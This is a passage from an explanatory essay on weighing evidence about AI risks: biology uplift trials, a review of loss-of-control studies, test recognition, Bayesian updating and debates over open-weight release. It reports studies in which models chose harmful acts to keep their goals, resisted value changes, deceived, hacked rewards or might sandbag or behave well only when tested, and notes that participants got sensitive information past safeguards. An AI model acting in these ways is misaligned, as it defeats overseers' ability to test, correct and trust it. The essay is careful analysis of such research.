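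Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, adds in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took four people more than a year. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies use before each release. He acknowledges that this approach works only for models whose safeguards a company can still tighten after release, so open-weight models need the trial before release.

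### Was the obstacle skill or bad advice?

One explanation for the null result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and can't easily get from text. If so, better chatbots might change little. To test this explanation, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and RAND analysed the AI group's conversations and notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans describe the analysis for SecureBio in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

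Rodriguez and colleagues looked at one of the core tasks, in which participants had to choose the right materials, entirely at a computer, before doing any practical work. According to the original records, 56 people requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most of them lacked practical skill. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and some then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate for the practical work could therefore have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 of 56).

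The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The null result is therefore a poor guide to newer models. Correct advice might still not have given everyone a 41 per cent chance of success, because the 29 participants who chose correctly may also have been more capable than the others.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that people working on biosecurity rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. Active Site's results only partly support this view. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells growing, which the planners had expected to be hard without a teacher. But more than 90 per cent of both groups failed to complete the core tasks, even with a laboratory provided.

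### Novices at a computer

Another study from February 2026 found much larger uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available.

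The study had 57 participants. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, alternating between using AI and not using it. The other 47, who could program, typically did one long task each, either with AI or without. The study produced many answers, but a large share of them came from very few people. The participants also knew when they were using AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. A few found some of the test questions online.

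The comparison with experts is weaker than the comparison between novices. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, so the study doesn't show that a novice with AI knows as much as a virologist. Readers also can't tell from a ratio such as 4.16 how well anyone did. A rise from 5 to 21 per cent and a rise from 20 to 83 per cent both give roughly that ratio, but they would have very different consequences.

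AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices were therefore not getting all the help available, and people may get more out of the same models as they learn to use them. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

### How both results can be right

The two ranges do not overlap, since the laboratory trial's interval ends at 2.62 and the computer study's begins at 2.63, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) groups the studies together as two randomised trials, although the ten people who answered the computer study's written questions alternated in a fixed order. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

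This is probably true, but it isn't a full explanation. Suppose a novice needs a correct plan and then has a 10 per cent chance of carrying it out, with or without AI. If AI raises the chance of a correct plan from 20 to 80 per cent, overall success rises from 2 to 8 per cent. Practical difficulty keeps both figures low, but a fourfold gain at the computer should still have produced a fourfold gain in the laboratory.

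The computer study's result might not carry over to the laboratory because the internet group there had eight weeks to find information that they could not have found in a few hours. In that case, AI would save time but add little to what people eventually learn. Hong and colleagues found some evidence for this. AI users first requested materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. The models may also have been good at the computer study's questions but bad at the particular problems that came up in the laboratory, as the reanalysis suggests.

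These explanations have different consequences. If AI mainly saves time, it matters most to an attacker in a hurry. If the models gave bad advice, the uplift could grow with each new model. A developer should therefore not use the laboratory result to dismiss the computer result, nor should it multiply the risk of an attack by 4.16. The computer study shows that AI can remove one obstacle, and the laboratory trial shows that novices still faced others in 2025.

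### Trials with newer models

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, reported a larger trial of an unreleased Amazon model. The 527 participants wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 139 of them worked on biology. Some used AI from the start, some never used it, and some wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI the next day. Experts then rated the plans without knowing who had used the model.

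The researchers decided beforehand what would count as material uplift. On at least one measure, the model had to improve both new plans and revised ones, and each improvement had to be statistically significant and equal to at least 10 per cent of the rating scale. The model met this condition for radiological weapons but not for biological ones. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and a repeat of the test found no material uplift.

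The radiological result makes the biological null result more credible, because it shows that the method could detect uplift. But the condition for material uplift was strict, so a model that helped people write new plans but not revise old ones would not have met it. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study depends on experts' guesses about what would have worked. Amazon was also testing its own product.

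*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, shows how easily people can read too much into a null result. In a planning trial with 20 people, some used the company's Beam model and others used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The average scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, and the median was zero for both. The company concluded that neither model gave material uplift. But nobody in the trial worked without AI, so it could at most compare the two models, not measure uplift. Kimi K3's average of 6.6 with a median of zero also means a few people scored far higher than the rest, and those few matter most when the weapon could kill thousands.

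Trials of trained biologists have given less reassuring results. In 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of 33 biologists with doctorates. Those using AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable. Anthropic's earlier trials had also found that AI notably improved novices' planning, which contributed to its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. A null result for novices in a laboratory is weak evidence about what AI can do for someone who already has the practical skills.

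### Rating the evidence on loss of control

Evidence is even harder to judge when the feared event has never happened. Nobody has observed an AI system permanently escaping human control, so researchers test AI systems for behaviors that might make this possible, such as deceiving people or copying themselves. In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 of these studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and rated three kinds of validity.

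- Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A model that recognises a public test may have memorised it, for example, without understanding its own situation.
- Content validity is whether a test covers the whole property. Resisting shutdown in an emergency is only one form of self-preservation.
- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the test, with other models and in ordinary use.

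Three of the authors independently rated each kind as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient, and they used the majority rating. Any insufficient rating made a study's evidence "speculative". If most of its ratings were cautionary, the evidence made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what the study found. If most were reasonable, the label was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The authors then combined the studies of each property. Some studies covered several properties, so the 19 studies produced 25 assessments.

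| Property | Assessments for | Assessments against | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting without help) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Copying itself without help | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Learning the wrong goal in training | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how it is scored) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
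| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and where it is) | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence on loss of control as "weakly plausible". They say this describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study earned a reasonable rating for external validity. Only one assessment reached either of the "highly" labels, and that one was evidence against the danger, because the models in that study had failed tests of situational awareness.

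The evidence on self-preservation shows why most of the ratings were cautionary. One study put 16 models through invented crises in which a model could preserve its goal only by doing something harmful. Many models chose the harmful act, but they may have been solving a puzzle or playing a role. In another study, a model resisted changes to its values much less often when researchers removed explicit information about the threat. The behaviour was real in both studies, but neither shows how often it would occur without such strong prompting.

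The review has weaknesses, several of which the authors acknowledge. They stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so the review doesn't cover models from 2026. They also favoured influential studies, which may over-represent striking results because those attract more attention than null ones. The ratings depend heavily on judgement. Stricter scoring would make situational awareness "highly implausible", while more generous scoring could make it "weakly plausible". All three raters are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, so it would be useful for people with different views to repeat the exercise.

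The overall label is also easy to misread. According to Uuk and colleagues, the literature treats these properties as necessary for loss of control. If so, a system that lacked any one of them could not escape control in the way the researchers fear, even if it clearly had the others. Readers should therefore look most closely at the properties the system shows least clearly, which here are situational awareness and self-copying. The authors avoid combining the properties into one estimate for this kind of reason, but a government official who reads only the summary may mistake the label for a verdict on the whole risk.

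They argue that weak evidence of a possibly irreversible harm calls for more research and monitoring, not dismissal or alarm. They also argue that regulators should not demand the same quality of evidence for every risk, because nobody can responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. This is reasonable, but if no safe test is realistic enough to establish the danger, none is realistic enough to rule it out either, and a restriction that stays in place until such a test is done will never end.

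### When a model may recognise the test

A reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety if the model could recognise the test. Suppose a test catches 90 of every 100 dangerous models when none of them recognise it. If half of them recognise it and behave well during it, the test catches only 45. The testers would see only that more models passed. In the earlier release example, waiting was worthwhile only if the test caught at least 57 per cent of dangerous models, so waiting for this test would no longer be worthwhile.

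A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is a smaller problem for worrying results than for reassuring ones, because a model that misbehaves when it can tell it is being watched may well misbehave at other times. But it can distort worrying results too, since a model that recognises an invented emergency may treat it as fiction and play the villain. Negative results on situational awareness are also hard to interpret, because a model that recognised the test might hide that it had. But if we assumed that every model that shows no awareness is pretending, no result could ever count as evidence against the danger.

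The same concern applies to tests of ability, because a model that deliberately does badly, or "sandbags", would make uplift look smaller than it is. Sandbagging probably doesn't explain Active Site's result. The participants asked practical questions over eight weeks of real work, and the simplest explanation for the bad advice is that the models weren't good enough yet.

Uuk and colleagues' questions about external validity include whether a study checked if the model recognized that it was being tested. Testers can check this by comparing the model's behavior in obvious tests with its behavior in tasks copied from ordinary use. If it behaves much better in the obvious tests, they should rely little on its good results there. A developer that plans to publish the model's weights needs stronger evidence on this point, because it can't keep checking after release.

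## Changing a belief by the right amount

Someone who knows what a study can show still has to decide how far to change their mind. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the answer, and it is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if a rival claim is true. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's mind, however striking it looks.

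### A worked update

In Active Site's laboratory trial, 4 of 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. Suppose that AI either has no effect on novices' completion rate or doubles it. How strongly do these counts favour one claim over the other?

A quick way to calculate this is to treat the internet group's rate, 6.6 per cent, as the true rate for novices without AI. If AI makes no difference, the AI group's true rate is also 6.6 per cent, and the chance of exactly four successes among 77 people is about 17.6 per cent. If AI doubles the rate to 13.2 per cent, that chance is about 1.4 per cent. The likelihood ratio is

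(0.066/0.132)⁴ × (0.934/0.868)⁷³ ≈ 1/16 × 207 ≈ 13

in favour of no effect. The fourth power comes from the four people who succeeded and the 73rd from those who did not.

This figure is misleading because nobody knows the true success rate without AI. Five successes among 76 people are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 3 to 14 per cent, and the ratio depends heavily on which rate is correct.

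| True rate without AI | Rate if AI doubles it | Ratio in favour of no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8% | 1.4 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 13 |
| 12% (the forecasters' median) | 24% | about 2,800 |

A better method uses both groups to estimate the rate. If p is the success rate without AI and q the rate with it, the probability of the whole result is proportional to

p⁵(1 − p)⁷¹ × q⁴(1 − q)⁷³

For each claim, we find the value of p that makes this as large as possible, and compare the two maximums. If AI makes no difference, q equals p, and the best value is 9/153, or 5.9 per cent. If AI doubles the rate, q equals 2p, and the best values are 3.9 per cent without AI and 7.8 per cent with it. Those rates would produce about three successes in the internet group and six in the AI group. The trial had five and four respectively, which is not very far off, so the likelihood ratio is only about 2.6 in favour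 of no effect.

Choosing the best-fitting rate is still a simplification. Averaging over every rate from 0 to 50 per cent, with equal weight on each, gives a ratio of about 4. With either method, the evidence is much weaker than the quick calculation suggests.

The ratio also depends on the rival claim. By the same method, the counts favour no effect by about 7 to 1 over a tripling, but by only 1.4 to 1 over a 40 per cent improvement.

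### What people who disagreed should now believe

Someone who thought before the trial that a doubling was 80 per cent likely had odds of 4 to 1. Dividing those odds by 2.6 gives about 1.5 to 1, or 61 per cent.

| Probability of a doubling before the trial | After, with a ratio of 2.6 | After, with the misleading ratio of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 28% | 7% |
| 80% | 61% | 24% |

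All three people should become less worried, but they should still disagree. The one who started at 80 per cent can accept the trial's result completely and still think a doubling is more likely than not. A critic who used the ratio of 13 would wrongly accuse that person of ignoring the evidence.

The table covers only two possibilities, that AI doubles completion or that it does nothing. Someone who thinks a smaller effect is more likely should divide their belief among more than two claims and update each of them.

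### Ranges that never narrow

A developer that can't defend a single starting probability may use a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability, and apply Bayes' rule to every probability in it. A range of 20 to 80 per cent becomes 9 to 61 per cent after the trial, which is lower but hardly narrower. A result with a ratio of 100 would narrow the original range to between 0.2 and 4 per cent.

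Evidence never narrows a range of 0 to 100 per cent, which might seem the honest choice for someone who knows nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the proof, which is simple in odds form. Evidence with a ratio of 2.6 against the claim divides the odds by 2.6, so a person who finishes at 90 per cent, or 9 to 1, must have started at 23.4 to 1, or about 96 per cent. The full range includes that starting point and the one needed to reach any other final probability, so the range after the evidence is still 0 to 100 per cent. This problem is called belief inertia.

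When someone represents ignorance as a wide range of probabilities, collecting more data may not narrow the range. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder imagines someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias and then sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. That should convince almost anyone that the coin is close to fair, but this person's range of probabilities for heads on the next toss stays as wide as before.

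A formula that Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, uses for a different purpose helps to explain why. After h heads in n tosses, a person's estimate of the chance of heads is

(γλ + h) / (λ + n)

where γ is their starting estimate and λ measures how stubbornly they hold it, in imaginary earlier tosses. With γ at 90 per cent and λ at 10, the estimate after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is 50.4 per cent. With λ at a million, it is still almost 90 per cent. A set that includes every possible λ always includes somebody stubborn enough to have learned almost nothing.

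Vallinder proves that excluding extreme starting estimates, say those below 10 or above 90 per cent, isn't enough, because the range would always still cover everything from 10 to 90 per cent. He suggests that limiting how lopsided the starting views may be would work, but his example places no limit on λ, so it seems to fail by his own theorem. Limiting λ does work. If it can't exceed 10, the range after 1,000 tosses is 49.5 to 50.5 per cent, even if γ can take any value.

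The limit is hard to justify. Bradley, who thinks inertia is no problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs, describes λ as how quickly someone jumps to conclusions, and says this is arguably a matter of taste. But many people adopt ranges of probabilities to avoid going beyond their evidence. Vallinder concludes that they must accept a largely subjective choice of starting set, which removes much of the advantage over using a single probability.

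Another repair is to discard starting views that predicted the evidence badly. Suppose a larger trial favoured no effect over a doubling by 20 to 1, and the rule was to drop any view that gave the result less than a tenth of the probability that the best view gave it. This would remove every starting probability of a doubling above about 95 per cent, and the range of revised probabilities would shrink from 0–100 to 0–47 per cent. After Active Site's result, the same rule would remove nothing. Someone also has to choose the cut-off, and an unlucky result could remove a correct view.

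Some researchers would change the rule for updating. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) proves that two common rules can never narrow a probability range of 0 to 100 per cent, while a third, Dempster's rule, can. But it warns that people who use imprecise probabilities must accept "intrinsic contradictions". *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes adding a layer of confidence about which probabilities are better models, but its solution depends partly on an unproved conjecture.

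The philosopher James Joyce argues that there is nothing to repair, because someone who truly knows nothing about a coin also doesn't know how tosses should change their opinion. He may be right about total ignorance, but a developer in that position would have no reason to pay for a test. The developer should exclude the extremes from its starting range of probabilities, explain why, and work out how much data would shift the remaining view that is most resistant to evidence.

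### When evidence widens a range

Evidence can also make a range wider, which philosophers call dilation. In Roger White's example, a friend knows whether a claim is true, and you know nothing about it. She takes a fair coin and writes "true" or "false", whichever is correct, on the heads side and the other word on the tails side. She then paints over the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin, and it lands with "true" facing up.

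Before the toss, the probability of heads was 50 per cent. Now the coin shows heads only if the claim is true, so the probability of heads equals the probability of the claim, which you put anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. If "false" had come up, your range would have been just as wide.

Something similar can happen with tests of AI models. Suppose everyone agrees that a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous ability. The test is crude, so a benign model is equally likely to get a high or a low score. A dangerous model would score low 5 per cent of the time if it did its best and 95 per cent of the time if it hid its ability, and nobody knows which it would do. After a low score, the probability of danger is 1 per cent if dangerous models do their best and 17 per cent if they hide their ability. After a high score, it is 17 per cent if they do their best and 1 per cent if they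 hide it. Either score therefore turns the agreed 10 per cent into a range of 1 to 17 per cent.

White thinks dilation counts against imprecise probabilities, because if you know that your range will widen whatever you see, it should already be that wide. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the range alone leaves out part of what a person believes. In the test example, each view about whether the model hides its ability leads to a definite answer, and the answers spread apart because the views differ. If researchers later find out whether the model does hide its ability, the range will collapse to a single number.

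This reply explains dilation but leaves a practical problem. Roughly speaking, free information always has positive expected value for someone with a single probability, but dilation partly undermines that result. Giving up ranges may not avoid the problem, since *Comparative Opinion Loss* (Eva and Stern) finds similar effects in a wider class of theories. A developer can at least record which assumption produces each end of its range. In the example, before paying for the test, the developer should also find out whether the model hides its ability.

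### A changed belief and a changed decision

A change in belief, whether large or small, reverses a decision only if it crosses the probability at which another option becomes better. In the release example, waiting is better than publishing immediately when the probability of danger is above 3.1 per cent.

| Probability of danger | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
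| 10% | −1.0 | 5.8 | Wait |
| 4% | 5.6 | 6.5 | Wait |
| 2% | 7.8 | 6.8 | Release |

A developer whose estimate falls from 10 to 4 per cent has changed its mind a great deal but should still wait. If the estimate falls to 2 per cent, the developer should release.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model is dangerous only if it doubles novices' rate of completion, and that the developer initially puts the chance of this at 10 per cent. With the ratio of 2.6, Active Site's result would lower that estimate to 4.1 per cent, and the developer would wait. With the mistaken ratio of 13, the estimate would fall to 0.9 per cent, and the developer would publish the model, a step nobody could undo.

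The developer can calculate beforehand how strong the evidence would have to be to change its decision. Getting to the break-even point takes a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 from 10 per cent and about 21 from 40 per cent. If a planned study is very unlikely to produce a ratio that large, the developer shouldn't expect it to change the decision.

Evidence that doesn't reverse a decision can still matter. When the estimate falls from 10 to 4 per cent, the advantage of waiting shrinks from 6.8 points to 0.9, which may justify a shorter wait. Near the break-even point, a tiny change in the estimate can flip the choice, but the two options are then almost equally good on average. The developer should record its estimate as well as its choice, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether a developer that kept its policy weighed the evidence or ignored it.

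A developer with a very wide range of beliefs can also go wrong by judging decisions separately. The philosopher Adam Elga describes two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, and the other does the reverse. Someone who judges each bet by its worst case will refuse both, although taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Similarly, a release might look too risky on its own, and a programme to help defenders too wasteful, but the two might be worth doing together.

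### How people revise their beliefs

For decades, laboratory studies mainly found that people update too little. In a typical experiment, a participant sees items drawn from one of two containers with known contents and estimates which container they came from. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, found that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough, and that they need two to five observations to change their beliefs as much as one should. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, had found that the shortfall was smaller when each observation was less informative.

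Later research suggests that people can update too much on very weak evidence. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, reviewed the experiments and found that updating too little was by far the more common mistake. But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that comparable single-observation experiments had never used a likelihood ratio below 1.5.

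In one experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks, which sometimes had nearly the same mix of suits. When the card's suit was less than 1.5 times as likely to come from one deck as from the other, people updated too much, and they treated very weak evidence as though it were twice as strong as it was. Basketball fans also overreacted to weak evidence, such as baskets in the first quarter of an imaginary game, and underreacted to stronger evidence, such as baskets in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and financial markets showed a similar pattern.

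Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people usually know which way evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat it as moderately strong. If people treat evidence about AI the same way, they will overreact to a single alarming anecdote and underreact to a large, well-run trial. Writing down even a rough likelihood ratio makes them estimate the strength of the evidence separately from its direction.

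The wording of the question may matter too. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) found in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* that people given the same information underreacted when they judged the underlying situation and overreacted when they predicted future outcomes. So a committee's reaction to a trial might depend on whether its chair asks if AI helps novices or how many novices will succeed next time.

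The best evidence on skilled forecasters comes from a tournament on world events that ran from 2011 to 2015. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 participants and 481 questions. The average participant made two forecasts per question, including the first, and changed the estimate by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters made 5.1 and changed theirs by 11 points. The most accurate people made small, frequent revisions, while those who often re-entered the same number tended to be less accurate.

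Not everyone should make smaller revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with smaller revisions, accuracy fell, and 65 per cent of participants would have done better with larger ones. The good forecasters made small revisions mainly because their first estimates were good. About an hour of training, which included advice to start from how often similar events had happened, made people's revisions smaller and their forecasts more accurate.

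The tournament may also be a poor model for AI trials. For most of its questions, news arrived gradually. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to fields such as drug trials, where a few highly informative results arrive at long intervals. A laboratory trial of AI is much more like a drug trial, so a large revision on the day its results are published may be right.

### Counting each piece of evidence once

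Bayes' rule lets people multiply likelihood ratios from different pieces of evidence only if those pieces are independent. Active Site's trial produced several results that look like independent support for the claim that AI helps. Hong and colleagues put the probability that AI improves success at a typical task at 85.5 per cent, or odds of about 6 to 1. In their analysis of intermediate steps, the probability of a benefit ranged from 80.9 per cent, or odds of about 4 to 1, to 96.4 per cent, depending on the task.

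The pooled estimate and the step-by-step analysis use the same 153 people, so multiplying these odds counts some successes twice. A participant who kept cells growing, for example, counts in both analyses. Someone who started at even odds and multiplied anyway would get about 25 to 1, or 96 per cent.

The correct rule for two results, A and B, is

combined ratio = ratio for A × ratio for B, given A

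Someone who already knows the pooled result should therefore ask how many times more probable the step-by-step result is if AI helps than if it doesn't. If the pooled result made the step-by-step result predictable, this ratio is close to 1.

Updating on other people's opinions can lead to the same mistake. Some forecasters lowered their estimates of outbreak risk after Active Site's trial, so a government that updated on the trial and then again on the forecasters' new median would count part of the trial twice. The same can happen with news reports, reviews and reanalyses that use the trial's data. Even a starting probability can already include the evidence if the person chose it after reading the headline.

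To avoid double counting, a developer can keep a list of the evidence with the underlying data beside each item. If two items share participants, test questions or an original source, the developer should treat them as one unless it can explain what the later one adds. It should also record and date its starting probability before reading the result.

### Models the study did not test

A likelihood ratio applies only to the claim that the study tested. Participants in Active Site's trial used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They got GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, and the trial ended on 22 August. The trial's list of models therefore includes Opus 4.1, although participants could use it only for the last five days.

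To apply the result to a newer model, a developer has to estimate how likely the result is to carry over. Suppose that before the trial it put the chance of a doubling at 50 per cent, both for the tested models and for the new one. It also thinks there is an even chance that the new model has the same effect as the tested ones, and that otherwise the trial is irrelevant to it. Its estimate for the new model should then fall to about 39 per cent, halfway between the original 50 and the updated 28 for the tested models. If the new model is clearly more capable, the estimate should also have started higher.

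If an older model gave novices substantial help, a more capable successor probably would too, unless its developer had added safeguards. A null result from a strong model is good evidence about weaker ones, but a more capable successor might still give substantial help. With open weights, people can also retrain the model after release, and those copies are untested, so a null result for the published version applies only partly to what people will use.

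## How first judgements about open release harden

Someone who revises a belief by the right amount after each study should end up with the belief the evidence supports, whatever they thought at first. But early judgements often harden until later evidence no longer changes them. This entrenchment can happen in people's minds, in institutions and in the supply of evidence.

An opinion is entrenched if its holder would keep it whatever the next good study found. Doctors are rightly certain that smoking causes lung cancer, but certainty alone doesn't make their opinion entrenched. The argument about open-weight models is a useful test case because many people took sides in 2023, when open models were much weaker than they are now.

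### Biased reading of mixed evidence

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. The researchers had invented both studies, and they swapped the methods so that the one paired with the deterrence finding for some students was paired with the opposite finding for others. Students on both sides thought the study that supported their own view was more convincing and better conducted. After reading the same mixed evidence, both sides said their views had become stronger.

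Lord and colleagues thought it reasonable for the students to doubt a surprising result. If there are good reasons to think a drug is safe, a single study that finds otherwise is more likely than usual to be flawed. But the students erred by judging the studies by their existing opinion and then treating those judgements as new support for it, which counts the opinion twice.

Later researchers have found stronger evidence for the biased reading than for the hardening. In 1993 Arthur Miller and colleagues found that people still preferred the study they agreed with. But the move towards the extremes appeared mainly when people described how their attitudes had changed, and much less when researchers measured the attitudes directly. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large survey experiments, including one on the death penalty, and found no sign that people moved away from evidence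 they disliked. So people who read an unwelcome study probably change their views less than they should, but they rarely change them in the wrong direction.

The bias also has a fairly simple remedy. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This corrected the bias, but asking people to be fair and unbiased did not. Someone reassured by an open model's low score on a hacking test could ask whether they would have trusted the test if the score had been high.

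### Reputations, business models and rules

An organisation can keep an early view even when many of its staff have doubts. In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to divide research money between two parts of an imaginary company. When the part funded first did badly, students who had chosen it gave it more money in the second round than students who had inherited someone else's choice. A company that has publicly defended or attacked open release has a similar reason to keep its position.

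Income can also affect a company's view of open release. When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended open models in July 2024, he pointed out that Meta didn't depend on selling access to its models. Anthropic and OpenAI do sell access, so they can lose customers to a free alternative. Lawfare repeats one anonymous source's claim that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Axios described the source as close to the Trump administration. One anonymous source is weak evidence for the frequency, but the companies clearly have an interest in a ban.

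Supporters of openness have interests as well. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution, with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. People with no model to sell can more easily worry about both the dangers of open release and the concentration of power. Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, led a 2023 paper arguing that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly, and in 2026 she described preventing concentrated power as the clearest argument for open models.

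Official language can outlast the situation it was written for. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for countries to encourage "open source and openness" and for better protection against loss of control. Some observers concluded from the first call that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risk. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the phrase to a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness against protection from loss of control.

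Open release has brought China benefits that would make a reversal harder. Webster lists foreign goodwill, customers for Chinese cloud services, and investors and recruits for start-ups that don't have enough chips to serve all their users themselves. He thinks a growing cyber threat to China's own interests might lead the government to restrict open weights, but he doubts that fear of political dissent would, because the government already watches the domestic internet closely.

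Rules based on a model's size can also preserve an early judgement. Such a rule would treat GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, the same as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, because the two have the same architecture. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, further training alone more than doubled the model's score on one hacking test.

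### When a decision limits the evidence

An early decision also affects what people can learn afterwards. In 2004 Russell Fazio and colleagues published experiments using a computer game where some kinds of bean earned points and others lost them. Players found out what a bean was worth only if they chose it. They learned to recognise the bad beans better than the good ones, because a player who wrongly thought a bean was bad avoided it and never discovered the mistake. The difference largely disappeared when the game revealed every bean's value, whether or not the player chose it.

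A developer that withholds a model, like a player who avoids a bean, doesn't see what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a test wrongly flags 10 of 100 harmless models, and their developers keep those ten closed. Nobody sees them in open use, so the absence of harm looks like the result of the restriction. All ten mistakes could last for years, even though the developers could correct any of them in a day.

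If developers wrongly publish ten dangerous models, people are more likely to notice, but nobody can recall the models. The developers also have less reason to look for harm, since they can do little except warn people, and a warning may damage their reputation.

Restrictions also hinder research. In March 2024 several hundred researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies not to suspend the accounts of people who tested their systems in good faith. If nobody outside a company can examine its closed model, supporters of openness can't show that releasing it would have been harmless.

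One company's release can provide evidence about another company's restriction. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, so nobody could see what would have happened if everyone had been able to download it. Four months later, Z.ai published a model with similar abilities, which began to provide some of that evidence.

### Early alarm, 2023 and 2024

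Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. In March, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. He expected that in a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Meta still released Llama 2 in July and allowed most companies to use it commercially.

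Much of the early alarm was about biology. In October 2023 Anjali Gopal and colleagues reported on an exercise in which participants used Llama 2, including a version without its safeguards, to look for information about a pandemic virus. They concluded that publishing more capable models would enable more people to obtain such viruses, however well developers protected the models. But no comparison group used only a search engine, so the exercise couldn't show how much the model had added.

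Some proposals went much further than the evidence. In March 2024 the company Gladstone AI, in a report commissioned by the US State Department, urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. Such a law would have been hard to repeal, because it would have prevented the releases that could show it was unnecessary.

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models and not yet restrict them. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for concern, and act if a model crossed them.

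The NTIA guarded well against entrenchment by treating its own conclusion as provisional, but it left most of the thresholds for others to set. Without them, people who liked open models could easily come to read "not yet" as "never", and people who didn't could read it as "soon".

### The turn in 2025

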